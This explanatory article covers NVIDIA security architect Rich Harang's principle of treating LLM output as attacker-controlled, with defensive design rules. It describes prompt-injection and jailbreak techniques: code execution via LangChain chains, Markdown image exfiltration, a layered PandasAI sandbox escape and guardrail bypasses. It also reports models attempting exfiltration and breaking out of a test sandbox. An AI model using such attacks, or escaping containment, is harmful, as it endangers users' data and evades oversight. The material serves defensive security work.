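# Rich Harang's principle of treating LLM outputs as untrusted input

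## What the principle says and the argument for it

Rich Harang is a principal security architect at the chipmaker NVIDIA. Since 2023 he and his colleagues have argued that software should treat the output of a large language model (LLM) as if an attacker had written it. An LLM produces text, including code and commands, from the text it receives. Harang is worried about people other than the model's owner whose words reach the model. The owner is usually the developer or a supplier the developer pays, and neither is likely to be hostile.

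Harang received a PhD in statistics from the University of California, Santa Barbara in 2010. He then worked on machine learning for network security at the US Army Research Laboratory, malware detection at Sophos and user authentication at Duo Security, before joining NVIDIA in August 2022. In *Practical LLM Security*, his slides for a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Harang (2024) describes part of his work at Sophos as building deterministic systems to compensate for the uncertainty of machine-learning models. His advice on LLMs takes a similar approach, putting ordinary, predictable code around a component that nobody can fully predict.

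### LLM applications and prompt injection

An LLM on its own turns text into text. The application around it assembles a prompt, which is all the text the model receives, and then handles the reply. In the simplest chatbot, the prompt is the developer's instructions followed by whatever the user typed, and the application shows the reply to the user.

Developers usually want more than this. With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the application fetches documents related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt, so the model can answer from them. A tool is a function or outside service, such as a database or an email account, that the application calls using model output. Harang's earlier texts use the term "plug-in". If the application also uses the model's output to decide further steps or take actions on the user's behalf, it is an agent.

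Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. The software developer Simon Willison proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), a day after Riley Goodside had shown that a model asked to translate a passage could follow an instruction in the passage instead. NVIDIA's usual example is a shoe shop's chatbot that the developer has told to talk only about shoes and never to insult anyone. A customer types a competing instruction and the bot insults the customer, so the only victim is the person who requested the insult.

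Indirect prompt injection is more worrying, because the attacker and the user are different people. The hostile text sits in a document, email or web page that the model reads while working for someone else. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications* gives a small demonstration in which an attacker who could write to a database of book preferences planted text that made the model name a title of the attacker's choosing. Harang told TechTarget in 2024 that indirect injection was among the most challenging attacks his team dealt with. In one case from his slides, the attacker silently shared a Google document with the victim, and the victim's own RAG application then found the document and put it in the prompt.

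### The wording and the argument

In NVIDIA's August 2023 blog post *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection*, the company's AI Red Team (a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses) advises developers to "always treat all LLM productions as potentially malicious" and to assume that anyone who gets text into the model's input controls its output. A year later Harang shortened this to "Treat LLM output as attacker controllable", and defined an attacker as "anyone who can get their content into an LLM prompt".

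The definition classes people as potential attackers based on their access, regardless of motive. It includes customers, colleagues who share files, and strangers whose web pages turn up in a search. Harang isn't accusing any of them of being hostile, but he wants developers to design systems that hold up if they are. The definition also explains why he considers RAG and tools so risky, since each new source of text adds more people who could be attackers.

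The argument behind the rule has four steps:

1. The developer's instructions and everybody else's data reach the model through one input.
2. So anyone who supplies part of that input can influence the output.
3. So the output deserves only as much trust as the least trusted contributor to the input.
4. So the trust boundary, the point in a system where data from a less trusted source must pass a check before use, belongs between the model and whatever uses its output.

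The argument rests on the fact that LLMs, unlike most other software, take instructions and data in the same input. Databases once had a similar problem called SQL injection, named after the language programs use to query them. Carelessly written programs pasted a visitor's text into a query, so a visitor who knew SQL could type a command where the program expected a name. Parameterized queries fixed this by sending the command and the values separately, so that the database never reads a value as a command. In 2022, Willison hoped for a similar fix for LLMs. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already took the instruction and the input as separate parameters, and that injection through the input still worked. By April 2023, Willison thought a fix would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

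Harang's slides illustrate the problem with a harmless example. A user asks for a German translation of a sentence, but the sentence is itself an instruction to forget the translation and give the square root of 144. One reply gives the root, another translates the sentence, and a third does both. A person might hesitate too, because the text doesn't show which part is the instruction and which part is the text to translate.

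How much influence a contributor gains varies from model to model and must be measured. NVIDIA wrote in 2023 that injection could force arbitrary malicious output "with a very high likelihood of success", and its demonstrations ran on text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of that time. Most such attempts may fail against a better-trained model. But the argument only requires that a contributor have some influence over the output, not control of it. The purpose of RAG is to let documents change the answer, so a model they couldn't influence would be useless for it. It is hard to let a document supply facts without also letting it supply instructions.

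Distrusting an output because an untrusted source could have influenced it is a worst-case rule. A reply may be sound even when the prompt included a hostile page. But the software that uses the reply receives only a string of text, with no label showing which source shaped which words, so the cautious course is to assume the least trustworthy source shaped all of them. The drawback is that one dubious web page lowers the trust given to an output that otherwise drew only on the company's own records.

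The check comes after the model because screening the incoming text would require telling instructions from data in ordinary language, which the model itself does unreliably. The software that receives the output has an easier task when the expected output is narrowly defined, such as a number, or an email ID plus the word "reply" or "forward". It can reject anything else, regardless of who caused it. Harang therefore says that the LLM should sit inside its own security boundary, which is enforced from outside and so holds whatever the LLM does.

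This advantage shrinks when the output is prose for a person to read. Harang lists tampered summaries and wrong answers among the attacks his team saw in practice. A false summary is still well formed, so no type or format check will catch it. Treating it as untrusted then means the reader has to be suspicious, which is much weaker protection than a program that refuses to run a command.

### Three flaws in LangChain

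The best worked example comes from LangChain, an open-source library for building LLM applications. Besides its core, the library offered ready-made "chains", apparently meant largely as examples, that passed a user's request to a model and used the reply to call another service. NVIDIA described security flaws in three of them.

The llm_math chain answered mathematical questions written in plain language. It put the user's question into a template that asked the model for Python code to solve the problem. It then ran that code in a Python interpreter and returned the result.

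The developers assumed that the template would restrict the model to mathematics. On that view, the trust boundary ran between the user and the chain, with the model and the interpreter both inside it, and code from the model could be trusted as much as code from the developer. But the template was only more text in the same prompt as the user's question. A user could supply Python code and have the model copy it into its reply, and the chain would run it. The real boundary therefore lay between the model and the interpreter, where the chain had no check. This allowed remote code execution, meaning that an attacker could run code of their choosing on someone else's machine.

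Few web developers would knowingly run Python that a visitor typed into a form. In llm_math, the same code appeared to come from the application itself because the model was the last component to output it.

NVIDIA was one of several parties to find this flaw. A third party reported it publicly on 30 January 2023, and two more reports followed in February. At the end of March, NVIDIA requested an entry for it in the CVE catalogue, the public register of software vulnerabilities. The flaw is listed as CVE-2023-29374, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. LangChain blocked the specific exploit in version 0.0.141.

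The other two chains had the same structure with a different service at the end. In one, the model read a web service's documentation and wrote the address for the chain to fetch. A user's text could change that address, and the chain would fetch whatever was there. This is server-side request forgery (CVE-2023-32786). The request comes from the application's server, which may be able to reach machines that the attacker cannot. In the other, SQLDatabaseChain, the model turned questions into SQL and the chain ran it on a database, so a user could get their own SQL executed. Parameterized queries don't prevent this when the model writes the entire query.

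NVIDIA's post lists the SQL flaw as CVE-2023-32785, while Harang's slides list it as CVE-2023-36189. The number in the slides is the one to use. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2023-32785* (2023), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, the CVE catalogue rejected the earlier number as a duplicate and directs users to CVE-2023-36189. The surviving record, MITRE's *CVE-2023-36189* (2023), covers LangChain before version 0.0.247 and links to a note on Harang's GitHub account. The security company Snyk also credits him with the report in *SQL Injection Affecting langchain package, versions [,0.0.276)* (2023), but it still uses the old number and gives a later safe version, 0.0.276. Harang's slides also credit another GitHub user with reporting the flaw.

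In each of the three LangChain cases, a user's text passed through a model and came out as a command, which the chain executed. The cases establish this mechanism but not how common it is, since all three flaws were in the example code of one library. LangChain's core was unaffected, and its developers had removed the chains from the core by the time NVIDIA published. Harang reports the same kinds of flaw in deployed systems and says he has helped to test and secure dozens of LLM systems, but he gives no counts.

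### Errors without an attacker

Harang's other reason for the boundary applies even without an attacker. An LLM predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and the application picks one at random from the likely candidates. Given enough picks, an improbable token will turn up. In an example from his slides, "-ing" is picked after the word "his", and every continuation from there is more or less nonsense.

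NVIDIA's *Best Practices for Securing LLM-Enabled Applications*, a post from late 2023, treats reliability as a risk separate from prompt injection. In its example, a user asks for a joke without the letter "e". The model's output includes a joke with two "e"s and a claim that it has none. When asked to count again, the model gives the right number but places one of them in the word "salad". Such an error matters more when another program uses the count than when it only appears in a chat window, so NVIDIA recommends much the same protections as for prompt injection, along with stopping early when the model's output is invalid.

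The argument from error covers a case that the argument from attack does not. If an analyst runs a model over private files that only the analyst has written, there is hardly an attacker by Harang's definition, but the model can still write a query that deletes the wrong table.

Model error alone would justify checking an LLM's output as one would check a careless assistant's work, but treating the output as hostile is justified only if an attacker might have influenced it. A developer can measure how often a model errs on ordinary requests and decide to accept that rate. The rate is a poor guide to the risk from an attacker, who looks for the one input that makes the model fail and then uses it again.

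Recent incident data support the less dramatic reason more than one might expect. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit known for its lists of security risks. In August 2026, it compared its members' risk rankings for LLM applications with real incidents for the first time. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that 7,714 incidents were collected, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Practitioners had voted misinformation, OWASP's category for false or misleading output, near the bottom of the list, but it ranked near the top by incidents. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that teams fight injection hard, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases.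 That may well be right, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried, and the data do not show which explanation is correct.

### Two premises that have aged

In his 2024 slides, Harang derives both hallucinations and prompt injection from a short list of facts about LLMs. Two of them look dated in 2026. One is that LLMs "don't reason" and only make statistical predictions. The other is that a sampled token is "locked in" because the model cannot go back and correct it.

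Current models write out their working at length before they answer. They find mistakes in it, drop one approach for another, and solve problems that take many correct steps in a row. They do this by predicting tokens, so "statistical prediction" is still a fair description of the mechanism, but it is no longer a persuasive reason to say that they do not reason. The claim about locked-in tokens is true only in a narrow sense. The model cannot erase a token, but it can write afterwards that the token was wrong and continue from the correction. It cannot take back output that the application has already acted on, such as a sent email.

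The four-step argument still holds without either premise. It rests on a different item in Harang's list, the lack of any intrinsic separation between control and data, and a model that reasons well still reads instructions and data in one stream. Reasoning may help the model notice that a planted instruction looks suspicious, but it may equally lead the model from a well-written false pretext to the wrong conclusion, as happens with intelligent people. The security writer Bruce Schneier, quoted in *Agentic AI and Security*, holds that any AI that may encounter untrusted input is vulnerable to prompt injection.

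The argument from error is somewhat weaker when a model catches its own mistakes, because it then makes fewer of them. But the argument would fail only if errors became so rare, or so minor in their effects, that nobody needed to plan for them. The 2026 incident record suggests that applications have not reached that point, partly because so many of them now act directly on wrong answers.

### Earlier and parallel versions

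Others had published most parts of Harang's idea before August 2023. Willison had diagnosed the problem eleven months earlier and compared it with SQL injection. Four days after his first post, he wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". The natural next step is to design for the case in which the attack succeeds. Nathan Hamiel of Kudelski Security had proposed this by May 2023. In *Reducing The Impact of Prompt Injection Attacks Through Design* (Hamiel, 2023), he argued that nobody could fully fix prompt injection in current kinds of LLMs and that developers should use design to limit the damage.

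The closest match is OWASP's first list of risks for LLM applications. The draft (OWASP, 2023), dated 1 July, came out a month before NVIDIA's post. Its Insecure Output Handling category covers applications that pass model output to other functions without scrutiny. The draft's remedy is to "treat the model as any other user" and validate its output. In its section on prompt injection, the draft recommends trust boundaries between the model, external sources and tools. Its examples of insecure plug-ins include one that accepts a complete web address and another that accepts a raw SQL query, the same weaknesses found in two of the LangChain chains.

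Harang is among the listed contributors to that draft, along with Hamiel, Kai Greshake and Leon Derczynski. Greshake and Derczynski appear as NVIDIA colleagues in Harang's 2024 slides. On his CV, Harang describes himself as a contributor to version 1 of the list. More than 100 experts took part, and OWASP names them together at the end without saying who wrote which entry, so the size of his contribution is unknown. Given the shared contributors, the resemblance between the draft and NVIDIA's post is unsurprising. NVIDIA's post added three flaws that anyone could reproduce, and Harang's talk added a definition of an attacker based on access to the prompt.

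OWASP has kept the category and renamed it. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* adds the phrase "zero-trust approach" to the advice to treat the model as any other user, meaning that no component is trusted merely because it is part of the system. The category fell from fifth place to tenth in the 2026 list, although its scope grew. Invicti attributes the fall to the other risks becoming more urgent. The assumption behind the category now also appears in OWASP's advice on prompt injection, which is still in first place. OWASP recommends designing the surrounding system on the assumption that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions, and restricting what the model may do and where its output may go.

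## The design rules for code, tools and permissions

If anyone whose text reaches the prompt may end up controlling the output, the code that receives the output has to limit what they can do with that control. Harang and his NVIDIA colleagues mostly do this with four rules. Applications shouldn't run model output as code. Tools should accept only narrow requests that ordinary code can check. Each request should carry as few permissions as possible. If an application does have to run model output as code, it should use a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can read, change or contact.

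### No direct execution

Python's built-in functions exec and eval run text as code. The code runs inside the program that called the function and can usually reach whatever that program can, including its files, network connections and passwords. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly*, a post from December 2024, describes a typical use in which a user asks for a bar chart, the model writes Python to draw one, and the application passes the code to eval on its own server. LangChain's llm_math chain had the same flaw, running model-written code to do arithmetic.

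In October 2025 NVIDIA still counted running LLM-generated code among the most serious problems its red team kept finding. Some developers start by running it to draw charts, then do the same for database queries and data analysis. The team advises developers to infer from the model's reply what the user wants, then map that to a fixed list of functions they have explicitly allowed.

Suppose a shop has a table of revenue by region, month and product, and a user asks how the regions compare. The application prompts the model for a chart type and a column name instead of Python code. The model returns "bar" and "region". The application checks that the first value is "bar", "line" or "pie" and that the second is exactly "region", "month" or "product". Then it calls a drawing function that the developer wrote. If the model returns code in place of the column name, the check fails and so does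 the request. An attacker with complete control of the output can only choose among nine charts.

A tool with fixed functions can do only what its developers planned for. A user who wants a scatter plot with a trend line may have to wait for a developer to add that option, while a model that writes Python could draw the plot immediately. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, its red team's advice from July 2026, says many agents have a command line because it replaces separate tools for each routine task. The team recommends avoiding command-line access wherever possible, but an agent that writes and tests software can hardly do without it.

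A fixed list of allowed commands can also be less restrictive than it looks. Many coding agents are allowed to run the project's tests or install packages. A test command runs whatever code the test files contain, and installing a package can run code its author wrote. An attacker who can influence the test files or the choice of package can therefore use these commands to run any code. The list works only if every entry is safe with every argument the check allows.

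### Links and images

A chat window can leak data without any call to eval. Many applications let the model format its replies in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and pictures, which the user's browser displays. To display a picture, the browser must request it from a web address, and that address can carry extra text after the server's name. An attacker who gets a document into the user's RAG data can therefore use it to instruct the model to include a picture from the attacker's server and to add the conversation so far, in encoded form, to the address. The browser requests the picture without the user clicking on anything, and the attacker's server logs the address with the conversation in it.

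The security researcher Johann Rehberger publicized this kind of leak in mid-2023, and NVIDIA's team was still finding it more than two years later. The version in Harang's slides uses a link instead of a picture. The planted text got the link past a filter meant to remove links, but the attacker still needed someone to click it. Markdown makes a click more likely because the displayed text can hide the real address.

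This counts as execution, since the model's text makes the browser contact a server the attacker chose. The LangChain request-forgery flaw made the application's server do the same.

NVIDIA suggests several remedies. A content security policy gives the browser a list of approved sites, and the browser blocks pictures from anywhere else. This helps only if attackers can't read the logs of an approved site. The application can show the full address before it opens a link, or make the user copy and paste it. It can also strip links and formatting from the output, or turn off active content entirely, which NVIDIA calls a last resort.

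Stripping links makes answers harder to check, and Harang also wants answers to link to their source documents so that readers can check them. *From Prompts to Pwns*, Lynch and Harang's 2025 Black Hat slides, recommends removing every link the model produces and using only links from static sources. In a RAG application, the software could attach the source links itself, since it fetched the documents and already has their addresses.

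### Parameterized interfaces

A parameterized interface accepts only a fixed set of operations with typed and checked values. In 2023 NVIDIA illustrated the idea with an email tool. The tool might require a message ID and a specific operation, such as "reply" or "forward", and accept free text only for the body. Its code might also strip any HTML from the body and block forwarding to anyone outside the user's address book.

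Suppose a hostile email gets the model to try to delete the inbox and forward a contract to an unknown address. Both requests fail because the tool has no delete operation and can forward only to addresses in the user's address book. The attacker can still get the contract forwarded to the wrong colleague. They can also put a false statement in a reply, because the body is free text. An attacker who is already in the address book could have the contract forwarded to themselves. The restriction also prevents the user from forwarding an invoice to a new accountant until the accountant's address is added.

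In TechTarget's *Nvidia AI security architect discusses top threats to LLMs* (2024), Harang says that a plug-in should also return its results to the model in a validated, parameterized format. Otherwise an attacker's text can pass through the tool and into the model's next prompt.

Parameterized queries protect databases from SQL injection by keeping the command separate from the visitor's text. The same separation would be useful inside a prompt, with the developer's instructions kept apart from the text of an email or web page.

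The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In it, David C, a technical director at the centre, argues that the comparison misleads people who know web security into expecting a complete fix. In one of his examples, a recruiter's system uses a model to score job applications. An applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may follow that instruction. Developers can label the CV as data, and companies can train models to give instructions priority over anything in the data. Both make attacks harder, but neither gives the model separate inputs for instructions and data. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterized queries fixed SQL injection.

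David C prefers an older comparison, the "confused deputy", which is a program that an attacker tricks into using permissions the attacker lacks. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he calls LLMs "inherently confusable" and concludes that they are unsuitable where the remaining risk is intolerable. For other uses, he recommends ordinary, predictable code that constrains what the system can do.

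Harang takes a similar approach. He can't separate instructions from data before the model reads them, so he applies the parameters after the model has produced its output, when a conventional program can check them.

This helps, but less than parameterized queries helped databases. In a parameterized query, the developer chooses the command and the visitor supplies only the value. When a model writes the request, an attacker may have influenced both. The email tool can check that "forward message 212 to Anna" is a valid request, but not whether the user wanted it.

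### Least privilege

A valid request may come from an attacker, so it matters whose permissions the request uses. Under the strictest rule, which NVIDIA published in its August 2023 post describing the LangChain flaws, each call to an outside service should get the lowest level of privilege held by anyone who contributed to the prompt.

Permissions often can't be ranked from lowest to highest, because one employee may be allowed to read the sales files and another the personnel files. The natural way to apply the "lowest level" rule is then to take the intersection of everyone's permissions, so an assistant that has read text from both the user and a stranger may do only what both of them may do.

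Suppose the user asks an assistant to deal with the morning's email, and the first message comes from a stranger.

| Action | User may do it | Stranger may do it | Assistant may do it after reading the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the user's mailbox | Yes | No | No |
| Send email as the user | Yes | No | No |
| Read the company's sales files | Yes | No | No |
| Fetch a public web page | Yes | Yes | Yes |

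The stranger's email can no longer make the assistant send a sales file to anyone. But the assistant also can't answer the email, look up the price the stranger asked about, or open the second message. It can do little more than summarize what it has already read. The rule removes most of what people want from an email assistant.

The last row also shows a gap in the rule. A stranger may fetch public web pages, so the assistant keeps that permission. But if the assistant read a sales file before it opened the email, the figures are already in the prompt, and the assistant can leak them by including them in the address of a page it requests. Intersecting permissions limits what the assistant may do from then on, but doesn't remove data already in the prompt.

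In its October 2025 post, NVIDIA called summarizing a day's email a valuable use and acknowledged that excluding other people's text often damages the application. It suggested letting the user exclude outside email, or keeping that email as a separate source. For shared documents, the user could choose between their own files, their organization's files and all files. These options keep strangers' text out of the prompt, so the assistant retains more of the user's permissions.

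The NCSC article recommends almost the same rule as NVIDIA's and credits it to a conversation between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista on X. NVIDIA's July 2026 advice is less strict. It recommends matching an agent's permissions to those of the user who invokes it, which would leave the assistant above with all four. Many companies had not done even this. The red team found several agents that held one person's credentials but took requests from any authorized user on the internal network. Anyone who could send the agent requests could use its owner's access, and the team could often extract the credentials and use them elsewhere.

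Whichever version developers adopt, they have to enforce permissions outside the model. If the application writes the user's name into the prompt and relies on the model to respect it, an attacker can use prompt injection to impersonate another user. The identity should come from the login, and the tool should receive it by a secure method such as OAuth2, a standard for giving a program limited access without sharing a password. In a RAG application, the document store should check the user's permissions before it returns anything.

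Checking permissions helps only if the permissions are right. NVIDIA's team has seen document stores that lost the original access restrictions because a company's documents were copied into them using a single, overly powerful access token. In other stores, permissions were updated late. Some companies had set the wrong restrictions on the original documents, and nobody noticed until they had a good search tool. Harang recommends using the tool to find such documents and removing the messy sources until someone has cleaned them up.

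### Sandboxing

Some applications can't replace code with a short list of operations because their purpose is to write and run new code. Harang's 2024 slides describe one that answered questions about a table of data. A topic filter first checked that the question was in scope. A model then wrote Python to answer it, and the application ran the code in a "jail", a version of Python with only some of its features. The user received charts and a written analysis.

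Harang's colleague Kai Greshake bypassed all of these defenses with one message built in layers. The first layer passed the topic filter, and the next controlled the values that the application extracted from the request. Another made the model write the code that Greshake wanted. That code escaped the jail to run the innermost layer, a command for the underlying machine. The jail blocked direct access to the part of Python that controls the operating system, but the code could reach it indirectly. The application also returned its intermediate results, including the filter's, so an attacker could see how each stage responded.

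The team blocked the release. For the longer term, Harang advised running the code in a hardened, short-lived sandbox. His slides give the example of an attacker who gets a shell, but only for 30 seconds and with no external network access.

The slides don't name the software, but it was very probably PandasAI, an open-source library that turns questions about data into Python. Lynch and Harang list the same five layers under the PandasAI flaw, CVE-2024-12366, so the two accounts should count as one finding. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-12366* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10. In *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025), the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which handles the disclosure of software flaws, credits Harang as one of five NVIDIA reporters.

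PandasAI tried to sanitize the model's code by blocking dangerous operations. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* explains that code could still call dangerous functions through other libraries that the trusted ones had imported. An outside researcher publicly reported a problem in April 2023, and NVIDIA reported more in June 2024. The maintainers released a first fix in July. In November they confirmed that it stopped NVIDIA's original demonstration, and five days later NVIDIA sent them a new one that got around it. The maintainers have since added stricter settings, one of which uses an LLM to judge whether code is safe, and an optional sandbox. NVIDIA considers only the sandbox a reliable boundary.

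A sandbox costs money and takes engineering time, especially if each piece of code gets its own virtual machine. In December 2024 NVIDIA proposed a cheaper option, in which the server sends the code to the user's browser to run in Pyodide, a version of Python built for browsers. The browser's own sandbox then prevents malicious code from reaching the server or other users.

Pyodide also runs outside browsers, where it has proved a weak barrier. *Sandcastles, Not Sandboxes*, an August 2026 report by the security company Cyera, describes the same design flaw in seven products, which stopped Python from importing some modules but left another route to the host. According to eSecurity Planet's *DEF CON 34*, the research led to four CVE entries with severities from 8.3 to 9.9, and the damage from an escape depends on the host. In NVIDIA's design the host is a browser, which still confines the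 code, but on a company's server it may be a machine that stores many credentials.

#### The January 2026 controls

Coding agents are harder to contain because they run commands on a developer's own machine with the developer's permissions. They also read a lot of other people's text, such as code repositories and proposed changes. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, a January 2026 NVIDIA post listed on Harang's author page, makes three controls mandatory for these agents.

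The sandbox must block network connections except to known-good destinations, so that an attacker can't send data out or control the machine remotely. It must block writes to files outside the agent's workspace, since some of those files run automatically the next time the developer opens a terminal. It must also block writes to the agent's configuration files, even inside the workspace, because they can contain commands that run outside the sandbox or instructions that shape the agent's later behavior. The developer may edit these files by hand but may not approve an edit by the agent.

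NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce these limits because the application can check a command before running it, but not what the command does afterwards. For example, it can check the command "run the tests" but not what the tests then do. Attackers exploit this by using a permitted tool to reach a forbidden one. The operating system applies the same limits to every process, however it was started.

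Network limits also help when there is no attacker. In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere said that one of Alibaba's Qwen models had tried to send data to a server in Beijing during a security test, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) adds that the data was only a placeholder and that the attempt failed because the sandbox had no route out. Cohere, a competitor of Alibaba's, saw such attempts in fewer than one call in 100,000 and couldn't tell whether they were deliberate. Outside researchers thought a training quirk was more likely.

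The controls inconvenience developers. Somebody has to maintain the list of approved destinations, and developers who get frequent requests for exceptions may start approving them without reading them. Full virtual machines add some delay, though NVIDIA says it is often modest compared with the time the model takes.

NVIDIA lists five risks that remain after the mandatory controls:

- The agent may take in a repository whose configuration already contains hostile commands.
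- A flaw in the kernel, the core of the operating system, may let code escape, because many sandboxes share the host's kernel.
- The agent may have access to passwords and other secrets.
- The product may remember an approval and apply it to a later, hostile action.
- A long-lived sandbox may accumulate secrets and exploitable code.

The team also recommends measures that reduce these risks, including using a virtual machine with its own kernel, rebuilding the sandbox regularly, requiring new approval for each exception, and issuing short-lived credentials that cover only the current task.

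In the tests behind its July 2026 advice, the red team found that network limits made its attacks slower and less reliable. But when it couldn't send credentials out over the network, it could often get the agent to print them in the chat.

Sandboxes can also fail to contain the model itself. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) recounts how, during internal tests, OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox that had no internet access and then broke into the network of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had switched off the safety filters for those tests, so ordinary products may be less exposed, but the sandbox was supposed to contain the models without those filters.

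The January guidance leaves the user to deal with one further risk, that the agent's work may be wrong or influenced by an attacker. A coding agent can obey every limit and still leave a harmful program in its workspace, and the developer may later run it outside the sandbox.

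## The claim that guardrails and alignment training are not security boundaries

Sandboxes, permissions and narrow tools work from outside the model, but developers also try to improve the model's own output. A guardrail is a filter or classifier that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks some of them. Alignment fine-tuning is further training that makes a model more likely to follow its developer's rules and refuse harmful requests. Harang recommends guardrails but doesn't want security to depend on them, and he implies the same about alignment training.

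Such measures can lower the rate of bad outputs, keep working against an attacker who studies them and adapts, or limit what a bad output can do. These properties are easy to confuse. A security boundary has to limit the damage even when the attacker adapts, but it doesn't have to make the model behave any better. The chart tool described earlier doesn't lower the rate of bad outputs, but it limits even an adaptive attacker to nine charts. A topic filter might stop 95% of hostile requests, but it has no effect on what happens after the other 5% get through.

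### The blocked project name

In his 2024 slides, Harang says guardrails are best suited to content moderation and to managing conversations with benign users. Someone who wanders off topic has no reason to evade the filter, so an imperfect filter can still handle most such cases. Harang considers guardrails generally less effective against attackers.

His example is a company application that searches internal documents, with a guardrail that blocks any mention of a secret project. A user asks what it knows about "project c" and then "project cass", and both times it replies that it found no references. When the user asks about "project cassiterite", it replies that it can't discuss that, which reveals that the project exists and what it is called.

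The application leaks the name because it gives one reply for unknown names and another for the name on its blocklist, so anyone can test a guess. A partial name doesn't trigger the second reply, but cassiterite is a mineral, and if the company names its projects after minerals, a patient user can try them all. Harang credits the idea, with a question mark, to a 2023 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues, *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*.

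A developer could make the application answer "no references" for blocked names too. That would close this particular leak, but the documents would still be in the search index, protected only by a filter. A user could ask about the project's budget without naming it, or ask for the answer in an encoding the filter doesn't recognize. Harang calls blocking specific queries or responses "inherently leaky". He considers guardrails "supplementary" and thinks the right way to stop a model from leaking data is to withhold the data from it, either by blocking the documents themselves or by keeping them out of the training and RAG data altogether. "No references" would then be an accurate answer to a question about cassiterite, because the application couldn't retrieve anything about it.

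The people working on the project still need those documents, so the application needs the permission checks described earlier. Data used to train the model is harder to withhold selectively. NVIDIA considers it inevitable that a model trained on sensitive data will reveal some of it, given enough queries, and advises against such training. It also advises developers never to put passwords or access keys in a prompt, even with an instruction to keep them secret.

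Others in the security industry have reached similar conclusions. Brauchler (2025), in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, writes that many developers treat guardrails as a first-order security control, which lets users gain privileges they shouldn't have. SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025) quotes Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity as saying that "AI guardrails are soft", and describes a test by his colleague Marina Simakov. The coding tool Cursor refused when she asked it to find access keys in a repository, but complied when she asked for the same strings under a different name.

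### What Harang's texts imply about alignment training

Harang doesn't appear to have published an explicit judgment on alignment fine-tuning. His view is inferred from three texts, and the stored copy of the earliest has no byline.

That text is the 2023 post on the LangChain flaws, in which NVIDIA wrote that prompt injection attacks "cannot be effectively mitigated". Since the same post has a section on mitigations, the claim presumably means that nobody can reliably stop a model from following planted instructions, though developers can limit the consequences. Nearly all the post's advice concerns the software around the model.

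A 2024 slide describes jailbreaking, or making a model disobey its system prompt or guardrails, as "still not a security issue" except under a strained interpretation. Harang told TechTarget that a jailbreaker receives the response he was trying to elicit, while indirect prompt injection affects someone else. Refusal training deals mainly with jailbreaking, so on this view it addresses a different problem from the one Harang works on.

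The claim depends partly on how Harang defines security. At the start of the talk, he sets aside ethics, fairness and trustworthiness as important but outside that definition. Someone who persuades a model to write malware hasn't broken into the application, but the malware may harm other people. Careful design around the model does little to prevent this, because the harm comes from the text itself and the person receiving it wants it. In such cases, guardrails and alignment training are among the few protections available.

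Jailbreaking also becomes a security issue in Harang's sense when a company uses a guardrail to protect confidential data. His list of attacks seen in practice includes guardrail bypasses that leaked potentially sensitive information, which is a good reason not to rely on guardrails for this purpose.

#### Why CVEs belong to applications

The most developed of the three texts is NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, published in September 2025. NVIDIA's author pages list it under Harang and at least two colleagues, Erick Galinkin and Joseph Lucas. The text argues that extending the CVE catalogue from ordinary software to models, as some people want, is almost always a mistake. The catalogue's policy defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

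They sort the proposed entries into three groups:

- Ordinary bugs in the software that loads or serves a model.
- Tampering with a model or its data before it reaches the user, which they would leave to supply-chain checks.
- Statistical behavior, such as memorizing training data or giving way to adversarial prompts, which application design has to deal with.

They then propose two tests for any entry. The first is whether the model has failed at its intended job of inference in a way that violates a security property. The second is whether the problem is specific enough to this model that a CVE number would help users fix it. They answer no to both in almost all cases. They compare jailbreaks to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts a database's contents one bit at a time through carefully chosen queries. The database works as designed, and the flaw lies in the application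 that exposed it. Likewise, a model that yields to a jailbreak is applying its parameters as trained, and the application has failed to detect or limit the hostile queries.

For alignment training, this implies that breaking their rules under pressure is something models do in general, not the kind of defect a CVE records, and the application has to allow for it.

The first test seems too easy to pass. If the model's intended function is only to turn inputs into outputs according to its parameters, almost nothing except tampering could count as a failure. A program with a memory bug also executes its instructions as written, yet such bugs routinely receive CVEs. If a company trains a model to ignore instructions in web pages and advertises this, then ignoring them is surely an intended function, and the model can fail at it.

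The second test is more convincing. A CVE entry normally lists which versions have the flaw and which version fixes it, and no version of any LLM is free of prompt injection. But if a new model follows planted instructions far less often than the old one, a notice to switch would help users of the old one, even though the new one isn't immune.

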